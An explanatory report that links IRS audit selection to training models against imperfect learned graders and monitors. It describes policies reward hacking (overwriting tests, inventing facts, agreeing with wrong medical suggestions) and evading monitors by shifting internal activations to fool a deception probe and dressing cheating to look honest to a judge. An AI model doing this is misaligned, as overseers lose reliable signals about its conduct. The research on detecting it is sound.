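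In what statisticians call the selective-labels problem, the true outcome is known only for the cases that somebody chose to examine. The problem came up in the dispute between TIGTA and the IRS over people who report business losses of $100,000 or more and no business income. Examiners had audited 1,142 such returns and assessed an average of $53,183. TIGTA counted another 33,176 that nobody had selected for audit and urged the IRS to run a national trial. However, the 1,142 weren't a random sample, and if examiners had picked the most suspicious returns, the others would bring in less. The IRS declined to run the trial. Auditing a few hundred of the 33,176 at random would have shown how much to expect from the rest.

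Selecting audits by DIF score is like sending the law firm's lawyer only the drafts that the grader marks down. She would correct the grader's false alarms but never see the invented liability cap in an annex that the grader passes with a score of 0.98. Reviewing some drafts at random is the simplest protection, although it finds rare faults slowly.

The IRS fits DIF only to random audits, and its officials have warned that problems with the NRP could degrade the formula. *Combining Operational and NRP data with Statistical Controls for Bias* (Roy, Collins and colleagues, 2022) explores how the agency could supplement the shrinking NRP sample with ordinary audits.

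The IRS has also changed how it draws the sample. For 2021, it used a model to sort returns into groups by how much they might reveal about new kinds of non-compliance, then drew 1,500 at random from across the groups. It chose another 2,500 whose filers were likely to owe much more tax. So it now uses active selection, but every return still has some chance of an audit. GAO criticised the IRS for adopting this design before evaluating it fully.

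Random selection can't reveal what examiners overlook. The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of the tax that individuals underreport. Its estimate of this underreported tax for 2014–2016 was $145 billion a year before adjusting for what examiners miss and $278 billion after. The IRS makes the adjustment by comparing examiners and estimating what the best of them would have found, so the estimate leaves out any kind of underreporting that all of them miss. Officials told GAO that they don't know whether the result is too high or too low. DIF also can't detect what all examiners miss, because it can only learn to predict what they find.

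### Collecting tax and measuring evasion with the same audits

Henderson and colleagues, who worked with the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could both collect tax and measure how much people underreport. They used NRP audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the outcome for every return. Each year, a program chose 600 returns to "audit" from more than 10,000. It received the results after a year's delay and then refitted its model, so its choices in the first two years were random. They repeated the test on 20 different subsets of the data.

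The greedy method picks the returns with the highest predicted adjustments. To estimate the average adjustment for all taxpayers, it averages the model's predictions over every return. A second version sets aside a tenth of the audits for random choices. The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS), works differently:

1. Score every return with the model, and group returns with similar scores.
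2. Choose a group at random, with better odds for groups at higher risk.
3. Choose a return at random within the group.
4. To estimate the average, divide each audit result by the return's chance of selection.

The last step corrects for the uneven odds of selection. A return with a 1-in-20 chance of being selected counts 20 times, because it stands for about 20 similar returns. This works only if every return has some chance of selection and the tax authority knows that chance.

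In the table, bias is the average error of the estimate, and spread is how much it varied between repetitions.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with some random audits | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| ABS | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

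The three targeted methods found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and the differences among the three were within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues conclude that an agency can get an unbiased estimate while giving up little revenue. They consider a biased estimate unacceptable for many public uses, even if it is stable.

ABS is unbiased, but its estimates have a very wide spread. Its typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 31%, compared with 19% for the greedy method and 10% for the greedy method with some random audits. Another setting of ABS reduced the spread to 24.5% but found $1 million less. Unbiased errors tend to cancel out over many years, which suits a tax agency. A law firm that needs one good estimate from one training run might do better with the greedy method and some random audits.

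The model predicted better when it was trained on targeted as well as random audits, so the IRS may be wasting information by fitting DIF to random audits alone. The researchers also tried favouring returns the model was uncertain about. This led to more audits of people with high incomes but didn't find more tax, possibly because adjustments at those incomes vary so much that extra audits can't remove the uncertainty.

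The greedy method succeeded on old returns, so this doesn't show how well it would work if taxpayers could change what they reported in response to the program's choices.

### Do taxpayers adapt?

Taxpayers report income more accurately when the IRS can check it. According to GAO, people misreport about 1% of income when employers or banks send the IRS substantial information about it, and about 55% when the IRS gets little or no such information. Some of that gap may reflect honest mistakes, since a plumber's accounts are harder to get right than a salary. But audit rates also seem to matter. When they fall, misreporting rises on some lines of the return, especially those that audits usually target.

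This is evidence that people respond to the chance of detection. It doesn't show that they have worked out which entries raise a DIF score, which is hard to study because the formula is secret.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models what happens when people do know the scoring rule. One player, Jury, announces a classifier. The other, Contestant, sees it and can change his features at a cost before Jury classifies him. Contestant wants a favourable result at the lowest cost, while Jury wants to classify him correctly by his original features.

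Suppose a tax authority wants to audit everyone with more than $10,000 in travel expenses. Relabelling travel as something else costs a taxpayer $100 in accountant's fees per $1,000, and each taxpayer would pay up to $300 to avoid an audit. If the authority announces a threshold of $10,000, everyone with up to $13,000 will relabel enough to escape. If it announces $7,000 instead, people with between $7,000 and $10,000 will relabel and escape, but those above $10,000 won't, because they would have to spend more than $300. The authority then audits exactly the people it wanted to, but those who relabelled have paid accountants to avoid audits it never wanted to conduct.

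This solution requires the authority to know what relabelling costs, and here the cost is the same for everyone. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods that come close to the best possible accuracy for a broad class of costs. For the general problem, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can find even a locally optimal rule in every case.

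Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits and penalties. In their example, a loan applicant can overstate her assets at a cost of 0.2, inflate her income at a cost of 0.3 or earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6. If the lender catches her lying, she loses another 2. With a 5% chance of detection, overstating her assets costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so she overstates them. At 40%, it costs 1.0, so she earns the credential instead. The two options cost the same at 20%. As with the law firm's enforcement gap, deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty.

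They also find that total welfare is highest when the audit rate is just high enough to deter cheating, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers harsh penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks.

### Taxpayers and policies in training

The IRS and the law firm both have a few expert reviews and a formula that scores everything else, and in both cases behaviour can shift towards whatever escapes notice. But a taxpayer learns very little about the formula, because he never sees his score and, at an audit rate of half a percent a year, would be audited about once every 200 years on average. Tax preparers who file thousands of returns can learn more. From 2014 to 2018, the IRS closed about 106,000 field audits under a strategy aimed at preparers and promoters of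 tax schemes.

The IRS protects DIF by keeping the formula secret, but the firm can't protect its grader this way because a policy in training gets the grader's score on every draft.

The scores also have different uses. A high DIF score can lead to an audit, but an examiner decides whether the person owes more tax. An error in the formula wastes an audit or lets a debt go unnoticed. In training, most of the grader's scores become rewards without anyone checking them.

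The largest difference is deterrence. TIGTA cites an IRS study that estimated the deterrent effect of audits begun in 1991 at more than 11 times the extra tax proposed directly in audits. The study compared whole states over ten years, so the figure is uncertain, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from people the IRS never audited. The law firm can't count on that benefit, because only penalties applied in training change the policy.

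## Why does a grader that agrees with experts fail once it sets the reward?

Suppose the firm's grader scores every draft, and the lawyer still reads a random 1% of them. She recognises every invented figure she reads, and the grader catches some of the rest. Write d(v) for the share of violations of type v that the grader catches. The chance of detection is then

a + (1 − a)d(v)

where a is the review rate. With a penalty F and a gain g, the violation pays whenever

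F[a + (1 − a)d(v)] < g

The table uses the same numbers as before: a = 0.01, F = 10 and g = 1.

| Invented figure in | Grader catches | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the contract | 90% | 90.1% | 9.0 | −8.0 |
| Annex | 5% | 6.0% | 0.6 | +0.4 |

If 65% of the invented figures are in the body and 35% in annexes, the grader catches 60% of them overall, which is enough to close the enforcement gap on average. But as training shifts invented figures from the body to the annexes, the share it catches falls towards 5%, even though the grader hasn't changed.

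With these numbers, a type of violation raises the policy's expected reward if the grader catches it less than about 9% of the time. The 5% catch rate for annexes is itself an average. The grader may catch only round numbers there, and the policy can then learn to invent numbers that aren't round. For those, d(v) is 0 and the net gain is 0.9, the same as when the lawyer worked alone.

### Why the highest scores contain the most error

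A grader whose errors cancel out on average still overrates the drafts it scores highest. Suppose the policy writes 100 drafts, and the lawyer would give ten of them an 8 and the other 90 a 6. For both groups, the grader matches the lawyer's score 80% of the time, scores two points too high 10% of the time, and scores two points too low 10% of the time.

| Grader's score | Drafts | Too high | Too low | Lawyer's average |
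|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 17 | 9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 73 | 0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6.0 |

All ten drafts that the grader overrates are among the 18 it scores at 8 or more. It gives those 18 an average of 8.1, while the lawyer would give them 7.0. Choosing them still helps, because the average draft deserves only 6.2, but quality improves by 0.8 points rather than the 1.9 expected from the grader's scores.

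Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for the case where quality and error both follow bell curves. The title refers to the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Write Q for the variance of true quality, E for the variance of the grader's error and C for the covariance between them. For drafts with very high scores,

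true gain ≈ measured gain × (Q + C) / (Q + E + 2C)

Suppose the quality of drafts has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the grader's error, which is unrelated to quality, has a standard deviation of 0.75. The grader's scores then have a correlation of 0.8 with the lawyer's, which would look good in a test. But on average only 64% of a draft's lead over the average score reflects quality, so a draft that scores 2.5 points above average is about 1.6 points better. Among drafts that score at least that high, roughly the top 2%, the correlation drops to about 0.4. The grader is therefore much worse at ranking the drafts that training favours than drafts in general.

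Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case, because quality keeps rising with the score even as the correlation at the top falls towards zero. They require the errors to vary less than quality does. If the errors vary more and also tend to raise the scores of bad work, the fraction can be negative. With Q = 1, E = 4 and C = −1.5, it is −0.25, so a draft scoring four points above average would be one point worse than average.

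### Errors the policy can learn

Picking the best of 100 drafts happens once, whereas training repeats the selection thousands of times and changes the policy each time. The effect of the grader's errors then depends on whether they follow a pattern. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the work is right or wrong. A systematic error depends on some property of the work, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to produce that property, but it can't learn to cause random errors.

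Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, work out the difference for REINFORCE, a simpler forerunner of GRPO. They first add random noise with an average of zero to each reward. The update still points in the right direction on average, and the extra variance from the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of episodes. They then add a systematic bias. The expected squared error of the update becomes

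variance of one episode's update / number of episodes + (effect of the bias on the update)²

With a hundred times as many episodes, the first term falls to a hundredth of its size and the second doesn't change. The second term is zero if the grader overrates every draft by the same amount, since that favours no draft over another. But if the grader favours annexes with invented figures, that error doesn't cancel out, however many drafts the policy writes.

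For pass-or-fail graders, a single number summarises the effect of random errors:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false alarm rate

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) interprets J as the distance from random guessing. In the earlier example with 200 held-out drafts, a pass mark of 0.5 accepted 30% of the bad drafts and rejected 3% of the good ones, so J was 0.67. A mark of 0.9 accepted 10% and rejected 25%, so J was 0.65. If these errors were random, the policy should learn at about the same speed with either mark. In theory, errors slow learning when J is positive, stop it when J is zero and send it in the wrong direction when J is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on writing code broadly agree with the theory, although accepting bad answers did more harm than rejecting good ones at the same J.

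Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems. It reached 76% with correct rewards. But a different model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%, so a positive J doesn't guarantee success.

The survey also describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that planted systematic errors in an arithmetic checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. When it instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", the model solved 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the untrained model produced the trigger, multiplied by how much reward the trigger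 added. A trigger that worked only half the time added too little reward for the model to adopt it. This is encouraging for the law firm because it suggests that a grader needn't catch every instance of a fault to remove the incentive for it.

A learned grader's errors are mostly systematic. It gives the same draft the same score every time, and it makes similar mistakes on similar drafts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that developers can correct for random errors if they know the two error rates. To correct for systematic errors, the firm would need to know d(v) for each type of violation, including types it hasn't thought of.

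### How the drafts change under a fixed grader

As the policy changes, the grader has to score drafts unlike those in its held-out test, a problem called distribution shift. One automated checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They add that hardly anyone has measured such changes during training.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how this can make the score rise while the work gets worse. They assume a fixed grader that accepts all sound work and some unsound work. Write p for the share of drafts that pass and q for the share of those passes that are bad. The share of drafts that are both accepted and sound is p(1 − q). Say 60% pass at first and a tenth of those are bad, so 54% of all drafts are sound. If training raises the pass rate to 90% but half of the passes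 are now bad, only 45% are sound. Moya and colleagues prove that the score rises while the share of sound drafts falls if and only if, at some moment during training,

p × (growth in q) > (1 − q) × (growth in p)

At the starting values, that means q is growing more than one and a half times as fast as p.

Whether q grows depends on two effects. The first is a feedback loop: the larger the share of accepted drafts that are bad, the more each update reinforces whatever distinguishes them from the good ones. The second is the effect of what the policy learns from its good drafts. For example, learning to fill in every field helps it complete contracts when the client's file has the figures, but may increase its invention of figures even more when the file has none. If the policy instead learns from good drafts to check the file, this can outweigh the feedback loop and make q fall.

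The firm couldn't see any of this in its training records, because the grader's scores would be the same if every draft it passed were sound. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of those scores can distinguish the two cases, assuming that nothing else in the records indicates whether a draft is correct. The lawyer's reviews would supply the missing information.

### What a KL penalty can limit

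The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability that the trained policy writes draft x, and Q(x) is the probability that the starting policy writes it. Training maximises the average score minus KL/β, where β is the optimisation pressure. The best policy for this objective is the exponential tilt that Dandapanthula and colleagues use.

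In the earlier example, where the grader gives sound drafts 0 and bad ones 2, training at β = 4 raises the share of bad drafts from 1% to 97%. This adds 1.9 points to the average score and produces a KL of 4.3, for a penalty of only 1.1 points. At β = 1 the penalty for the same change would be 4.3 points, so the best policy raises the share of bad drafts only to 7%. But the stronger penalty would also hold back real improvements, because KL depends only on how much the probabilities change, regardless of which drafts are better. Moya and colleagues prove that no such penalty can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing sound work.

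Under some conditions, even a very small KL gives no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the grader's score as true quality plus an error. If the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, a policy can raise its average score by writing a few drafts with extremely high scores and leaving the rest unchanged.

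The table shows the KL for a policy that gains at least ten points this way. The share of starting drafts that score above t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Minimum score of the extreme drafts | Share of drafts needed | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

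With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same ten points at a KL arbitrarily close to zero. In the last row, 99.99% of the drafts are no better or worse than before, so the average quality has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed score. If true quality is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes only from the grader's errors, these policies can earn unlimited rewards while their work is no better than the starting policy's.

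The theorem doesn't show that training will find these policies. Other policies with a higher KL may score better, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to move toward those. The problem also can't arise if the score has an upper limit, so the firm could avoid it by using the pass probability as the reward instead of a Bradley-Terry grader's raw score, which has no upper limit. That wouldn't prevent the policy from producing 97% bad drafts, though, because no score in that example is above 2.

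*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. The paper proves that this bounds the score for some heavy tails, such as one that falls like e^(−√t). The tail in the table is heavier than the theorem allows, but the order-2 Rényi divergence is still about 4.6 in all three rows, so the policy can't reduce the penalty by choosing rarer drafts. In the paper's experiments, the Rényi penalty also kept the grader's score closer to the reference score than KL did.

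Heavy tails may be uncommon in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most looked light-tailed, and one result was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring texts. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced that text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

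### When an imperfect grader still improves the policy

Kwa and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for light-tailed errors. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the policy's work better without limit, even when the grader is very noisy.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error depends on quality but averages zero at every level of quality, which looks almost as good as independence. Quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The grader's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on drafts within one point of the average, and it makes no errors on the rest. A score above 5 is then nearly 19,000 times as likely to come from an ordinary draft with a lucky error as from an excellent one. They say average quality returns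 to 0 as the score rises, although the formula gives a limit of 1. Either way, higher scores eventually stop bringing better work. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why other researchers have seen quality fall in training even though reward models look light-tailed.

Heavy-tailed errors can also do more harm when they depend on a draft's quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes measures that become useless to pursue from those that become harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful case where the worst drafts tend to receive the largest errors. In one version, average quality is 1 across all drafts but only about 0.01 among those that score above 100.

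A grader's errors matter less if the policy can't reach them. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that wrong scores for outputs the starting policy almost never produces have a negligible effect on training. At first this seems to contradict Dandapanthula and colleagues, who found that rare errors can take over. The two results differ in how rare the errors are and how hard the policy trains. Under the exponential tilt, bad drafts make up half of the output when

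pressure × overrating = ln[(1 − p) / p]

where p is now their share before training and the overrating is how far they outscore sound drafts. For a fault in 1% of drafts, that happens at 4.6. For a fault in one draft in a billion, it takes 20.7, and in a run of 100,000 drafts the policy would probably never write one for the grader to reward. The theorem by Shang and colleagues contains the same trade-off, because the starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

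Shang and colleagues also find that some grader errors do little harm, even when the policy can produce the drafts they affect. If the grader misscores a poor draft but still places it below the policy's average, training generally makes that draft less likely anyway. Some errors even help. Suppose a policy often writes mediocre drafts and very rarely excellent ones. An accurate grader rewards the mediocre drafts for being above average, and training can get stuck on them for a long time. A grader that wrongly marks them down pushes the policy towards the excellent ones sooner.

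A small language model trained to follow two instructions at once showed a similar effect. If one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. The proofs cover simplified policies with a single prompt and no sampling noise, so they are better evidence that such errors exist than that these errors are common in a grader for contracts.

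These findings cast doubt on the usual practice of choosing a grader by how often it agrees with experts. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model in place of human judgement. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produced was below 0.4 and sometimes negative, even for measures of accuracy that ignored errors the theory considers harmless. If the firm had two graders and one agreed with the lawyer slightly more often on the 200 held-out drafts, that would be weak evidence that it would train the better policy.

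## What happened when models were trained against learned graders?

To see when a policy starts to exploit its grader, researchers need to know both the grader's score and the true quality of the work throughout training. Each of these experiments therefore replaces the human expert with a larger reward model, a proof checker, a set of software tests or a reference text.

### Quality peaks while the score keeps rising

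Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) described the best-known of these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the expert. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller graders and scored the results with the large model.

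The small graders' scores kept rising during training. The large model's score rose at first, then peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the large model's score:

true gain = d × (α − β ln d), where d = √KL

KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the results for each grader. The peak comes where ln d = α/β − 1. Measured against its own peak, the curve has the same shape whatever the constants are:

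| KL, as a multiple of KL at the peak | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the peak gain | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% | 0% |

A policy that stops at a quarter of the best KL has 85% of the possible gain. One that goes to four times the best KL has lost 39% of it, and at 7.4 times it is no better than before training. Stopping too early therefore loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor. The firm couldn't find the peak from the grader's scores, because they rise both before and after it. The formula is only a fit to one set of experiments, and other tasks may have differently shaped curves.

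Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made a similar comparison with a small language model of half a billion parameters. Their grader and reference were both reward models, and they agreed 85.7% of the time. The researchers treat this grader as intermediate in quality, between graders with 73.6% and 95.2% agreement. They used no KL penalty and averaged the results over five runs.

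With GRPO, the policy peaked at a KL of about 39, after gaining 1.27 points on the reference and 2.80 on the grader. With PPO, an older relative of GRPO, it peaked at a KL of about 27, with gains of 1.20 and 2.35. Training against a grader that was wrong about one comparison in seven therefore still improved the policy, but training past these peaks brought no further improvement. The two reward models use different scales, so the gap between 1.27 and 2.80 doesn't measure exploitation by itself. The evidence of exploitation is that the reference score stopped rising before the grader's score did.

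In both studies, the reference was also a model fitted to preferences. If the reference shares some of the small grader's errors, the policy can exploit them without lowering either score, so the experiments would understate the problem.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker is a firmer standard. The checker for Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows. Checking can be slow. In one set-up, each training step produced 1,024 proofs, and 64 checkers running in parallel took about 420 seconds to check them, or 40% of the training step's total time.

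Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, tried to save some of that time by predicting Lean's verdicts. Lean plays the part of the expert here, and 4.84 million proofs with Lean's verdicts serve as the reviewed episodes. The researchers built three graders:

- A small classifier with 395 million parameters estimates the probability that a proof is valid.
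- A large classifier with 8 billion parameters does the same.
- A two-stage grader starts with the large classifier. If a proof scores at least 0.5, a second model with 4 billion parameters writes out the messages it expects from Lean, line by line. The grader accepts the proof only if the second model predicts no error.

Milikic and colleagues tested the graders on 68,932 proofs written by three other models. The two-stage grader was right 87.8% of the time, and the large classifier was right 83.1% of the time after they raised its pass mark to 0.86. The small classifier was right only 58.6% of the time, slightly worse than rejecting every proof, since 59.2% were invalid. It was much better at ranking, and scored a valid proof above an invalid one 86% of the time. A higher pass mark would probably have made it more accurate, but they left the mark at 0.5.

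During training, Lean and the two-stage learned grader start on each batch at the same time. The grader finishes after about 90 seconds, by which time Lean has checked about 43% of the proofs. The system uses Lean's exact verdicts for those proofs and the grader's predictions for the rest, and cancels the unfinished checks. This shortens a training step from about 1,050 seconds to 720.

The policy was an 8-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO for one pass through 21,800 problems, or about 170 steps. The researchers then tested it on 488 competition-style problems and checked every answer with Lean. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

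| Source of rewards | In one attempt | Within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8 | 72.8 |
| Lean only, up to 60 seconds per proof | 62.4 | 71.3 |
| Lean and two-stage grader | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| Lean and two-stage grader, second run | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Lean only, up to 13 seconds per proof | 59.8 | 69.7 |
| Two-stage grader only | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Lean and large classifier | 57.6 | 70.3 |
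| Lean and small classifier | 48.4 | 63.1 |

Mixing exact and predicted verdicts worked about as well as waiting for Lean. The difference between 62.2% and 62.4% is smaller than the variation between repeated tests of the same model. Giving Lean less time took no longer than the mixed method but produced worse results. One likely reason is that a short time limit withholds rewards from correct proofs that are slow to check. When Milikic and colleagues gave ten minutes each to 870 proofs that had exceeded the 60-second limit, Lean reached a verdict on 797 of them, and 58% of those were valid. The two-stage grader accepted 80% of the valid ones, so its predictions can recover rewards lost to the time limit.

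Training with the two-stage grader and no exact verdicts gained 5.2 points, compared with 8.6 for Lean. That run is the closest to the law firm's position, since the lawyer reads only 1% of the drafts. But the firm would fit its grader to a thousand labels, and this one had nearly five million. Training the grader also took about 730 GPU-hours. It saved about 130 hours in each later run, so it would take six runs to make up that time.

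After training against the small classifier, the policy was worse at proofs than before, even though Lean still graded about a third of them.

### How the false acceptances grew

Milikic and colleagues continued three of these runs to step 250, then used Lean to check every proof from three of the steps. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each grader accepted.

| Grader | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
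|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% |
| Large classifier | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% |
| Small classifier | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The graders stayed fixed throughout, so only the proofs changed. The two-stage grader's false acceptances rose by eight points in the first 100 steps but only three in the next 125. The large classifier's performance kept getting worse.

The small classifier ended up accepting nearly every proof, so its accuracy was close to the share of proofs that were valid. That share was about 29% at step 125 and 34% at step 250, down from at least 52% at step 25, a bound inferred from the classifier's error rates. The policy's proofs were getting worse while almost every proof that Lean hadn't checked earned a reward.

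These rates cover all the proofs, including those where Lean's verdict overrode the grader's. At step 250, an estimated 16% of invalid proofs earned a reward in the two-stage run, 44% in the run with the large classifier and 66% in the run with the small one. These estimates assume that invalid proofs were as likely as valid ones to get an exact verdict in time, and that the grader was equally accurate on proofs with and without such a verdict. The true figures could be higher or lower, because the proofs Lean checked were the ones it finished first rather than a random sample.

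The 43% of proofs that Lean checks leave out the slow ones, which matters for anyone applying the result to human review. A lawyer who reads a random 43% of drafts has the same chance of catching a fault wherever it occurs, but a fault that occurs mainly in slow proofs would escape most of Lean's exact checks. Such a system may even encourage slow proofs, because when the grader accepts everything, an invalid proof fails only if Lean finishes checking it in time. The evidence for this is weak. In the run with the small classifier, the share of proofs checked in time fell from 36.7% to 28.5% by step 125 but was back at 33.4% by step 250.

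The test results in the earlier table come from around step 170, and the researchers report none for step 250, so we don't know whether a false-acceptance rate of 28.9% eventually lowers the policy's quality. The mixed rewards matched Lean in two runs, but each of the other methods was run only once. Milikic and colleagues suggest updating the grader between training cycles with the exact verdicts it has gathered, but they didn't try it.

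### Monitors for a faulty reward

Developers can also use a learned grader to guard a reward that has a known or suspected flaw. A grader that looks for bad conduct instead of overall quality is called a monitor, and the training system can subtract points whenever the monitor flags an episode. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested monitors on three tasks, each with a loophole that the policy discovered without any prompting:

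- In the coding task, the policy earns 3 points for passing a set of tests and half a point for code that compiles. The loophole lets it replace the tests with its own.
- In the medical task, a patient asks a question and suggests an answer, which is wrong half the time. The policy earns 1 point for matching a doctor's answer and half a point for agreeing with a wrong suggestion.
- In the biography task, the policy writes a paragraph about a famous person. The reward adds scores for detail, correctness and quality, but counts detail twice, so the policy can gain by making up facts.

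The original tests determined whether the code was correct. On the other two tasks, language models judged the policy's text by comparing it with a doctor's answer or a Wikipedia article. People agreed with the medical verdicts in 48 of 50 cases and with 88.5% of the verdicts on biographical facts.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, which answered without writing out its reasoning first. The researchers trained it with GRPO and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. They counted a coding run as a failure if the policy cheated more often than it answered correctly, or if its rate of correct answers fell below half the original rate.

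The first two monitors for the coding task were an activation probe trained to detect deception in unrelated conversations and a prompted judge, Qwen3 235B, given a general description of cheating that didn't mention the loophole. A flagged answer lost 3 points. Most runs still ended in cheating. The policy trained with the judge solved slightly more problems honestly than the untrained model, and the policy trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than a policy trained without the loophole.

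### Random errors are easier to live with

To test whether inaccuracy was the problem, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by reversing a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy prevented cheating and preserved honest performance at least as well as the real monitors, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. The real monitors' errors were systematic, so the policy could learn to exploit them.

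The rewards in the coding task show how accurate a monitor with random errors has to be. Let q be its accuracy and s the policy's chance of solving a problem honestly. If honest code always compiles, the average rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 3q

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − q)

The last term is the cost of false alarms. The honest attempt pays better whenever

q > 1 − s/2

When cheating broke out, the policy was solving about 35% of problems, so the monitor needed an accuracy above 82.5% for honest attempts to earn more than cheating. At 90% accuracy, cheating earns 0.8 points and an honest attempt earns 1.25. At 70%, cheating earns 1.4 and an honest attempt earns only 0.65. Although the 70% monitor rewarded cheating more than honest attempts, it did at least as well as the real monitors.

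### Two ways to evade a probe

The policy evaded the probe in two stages. It first adopted kinds of cheating that the probe had scored too low from the start. Later, its internal activations also changed, so the same text scored lower than before.

Wong and colleagues separated the two effects by running the policy's answers through the original model as well. If the probe scores the trained model's activations lower than the original model's, the text can't be the cause. The deception probe scored the trained model's activations 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's only information about the probe was the penalty, and earlier research had suggested that a penalty alone wouldn't produce this effect.

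The firm could avoid the second kind of evasion by attaching its probe to a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations don't change during training. Running the copy takes extra computation, which offsets some of the computation saved by using a probe. A frozen copy also doesn't prevent the first kind of evasion.

A new probe, fitted to examples of cheating from three training runs with no monitor, did much better. When the researchers repeated those runs with the new probe in place, none ended in cheating and the activations didn't shift. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven runs with new seeds, but in those runs the activations shifted by −0.32, about as much as with the original probe.

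These results support using a throwaway copy, as Dandapanthula and colleagues do, but a probe fitted to one run's misconduct worked without any sign of evasion only when the policy followed the same path again. Evasion returned when little more than the order of the training problems changed. It did less harm than before, because the policy never went back to widespread cheating.

### Judges and misleading text

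The judge reads only text, so a shift in activations can't affect it, but the policy's text also changed in ways that made cheating harder for the judge to recognise. The researchers used a language model to identify features of the answers and tested 70 of them. Of these, 37 had a statistically significant but weak link with whether the judge caught the cheating. In general, the features that misled the judge made a cheating answer look more like careful, honest work. One of them appeared in 5% of cheating answers without a monitor and 29% with the judge in place. The judge's instructions were to disregard claims in the text about what the code did.

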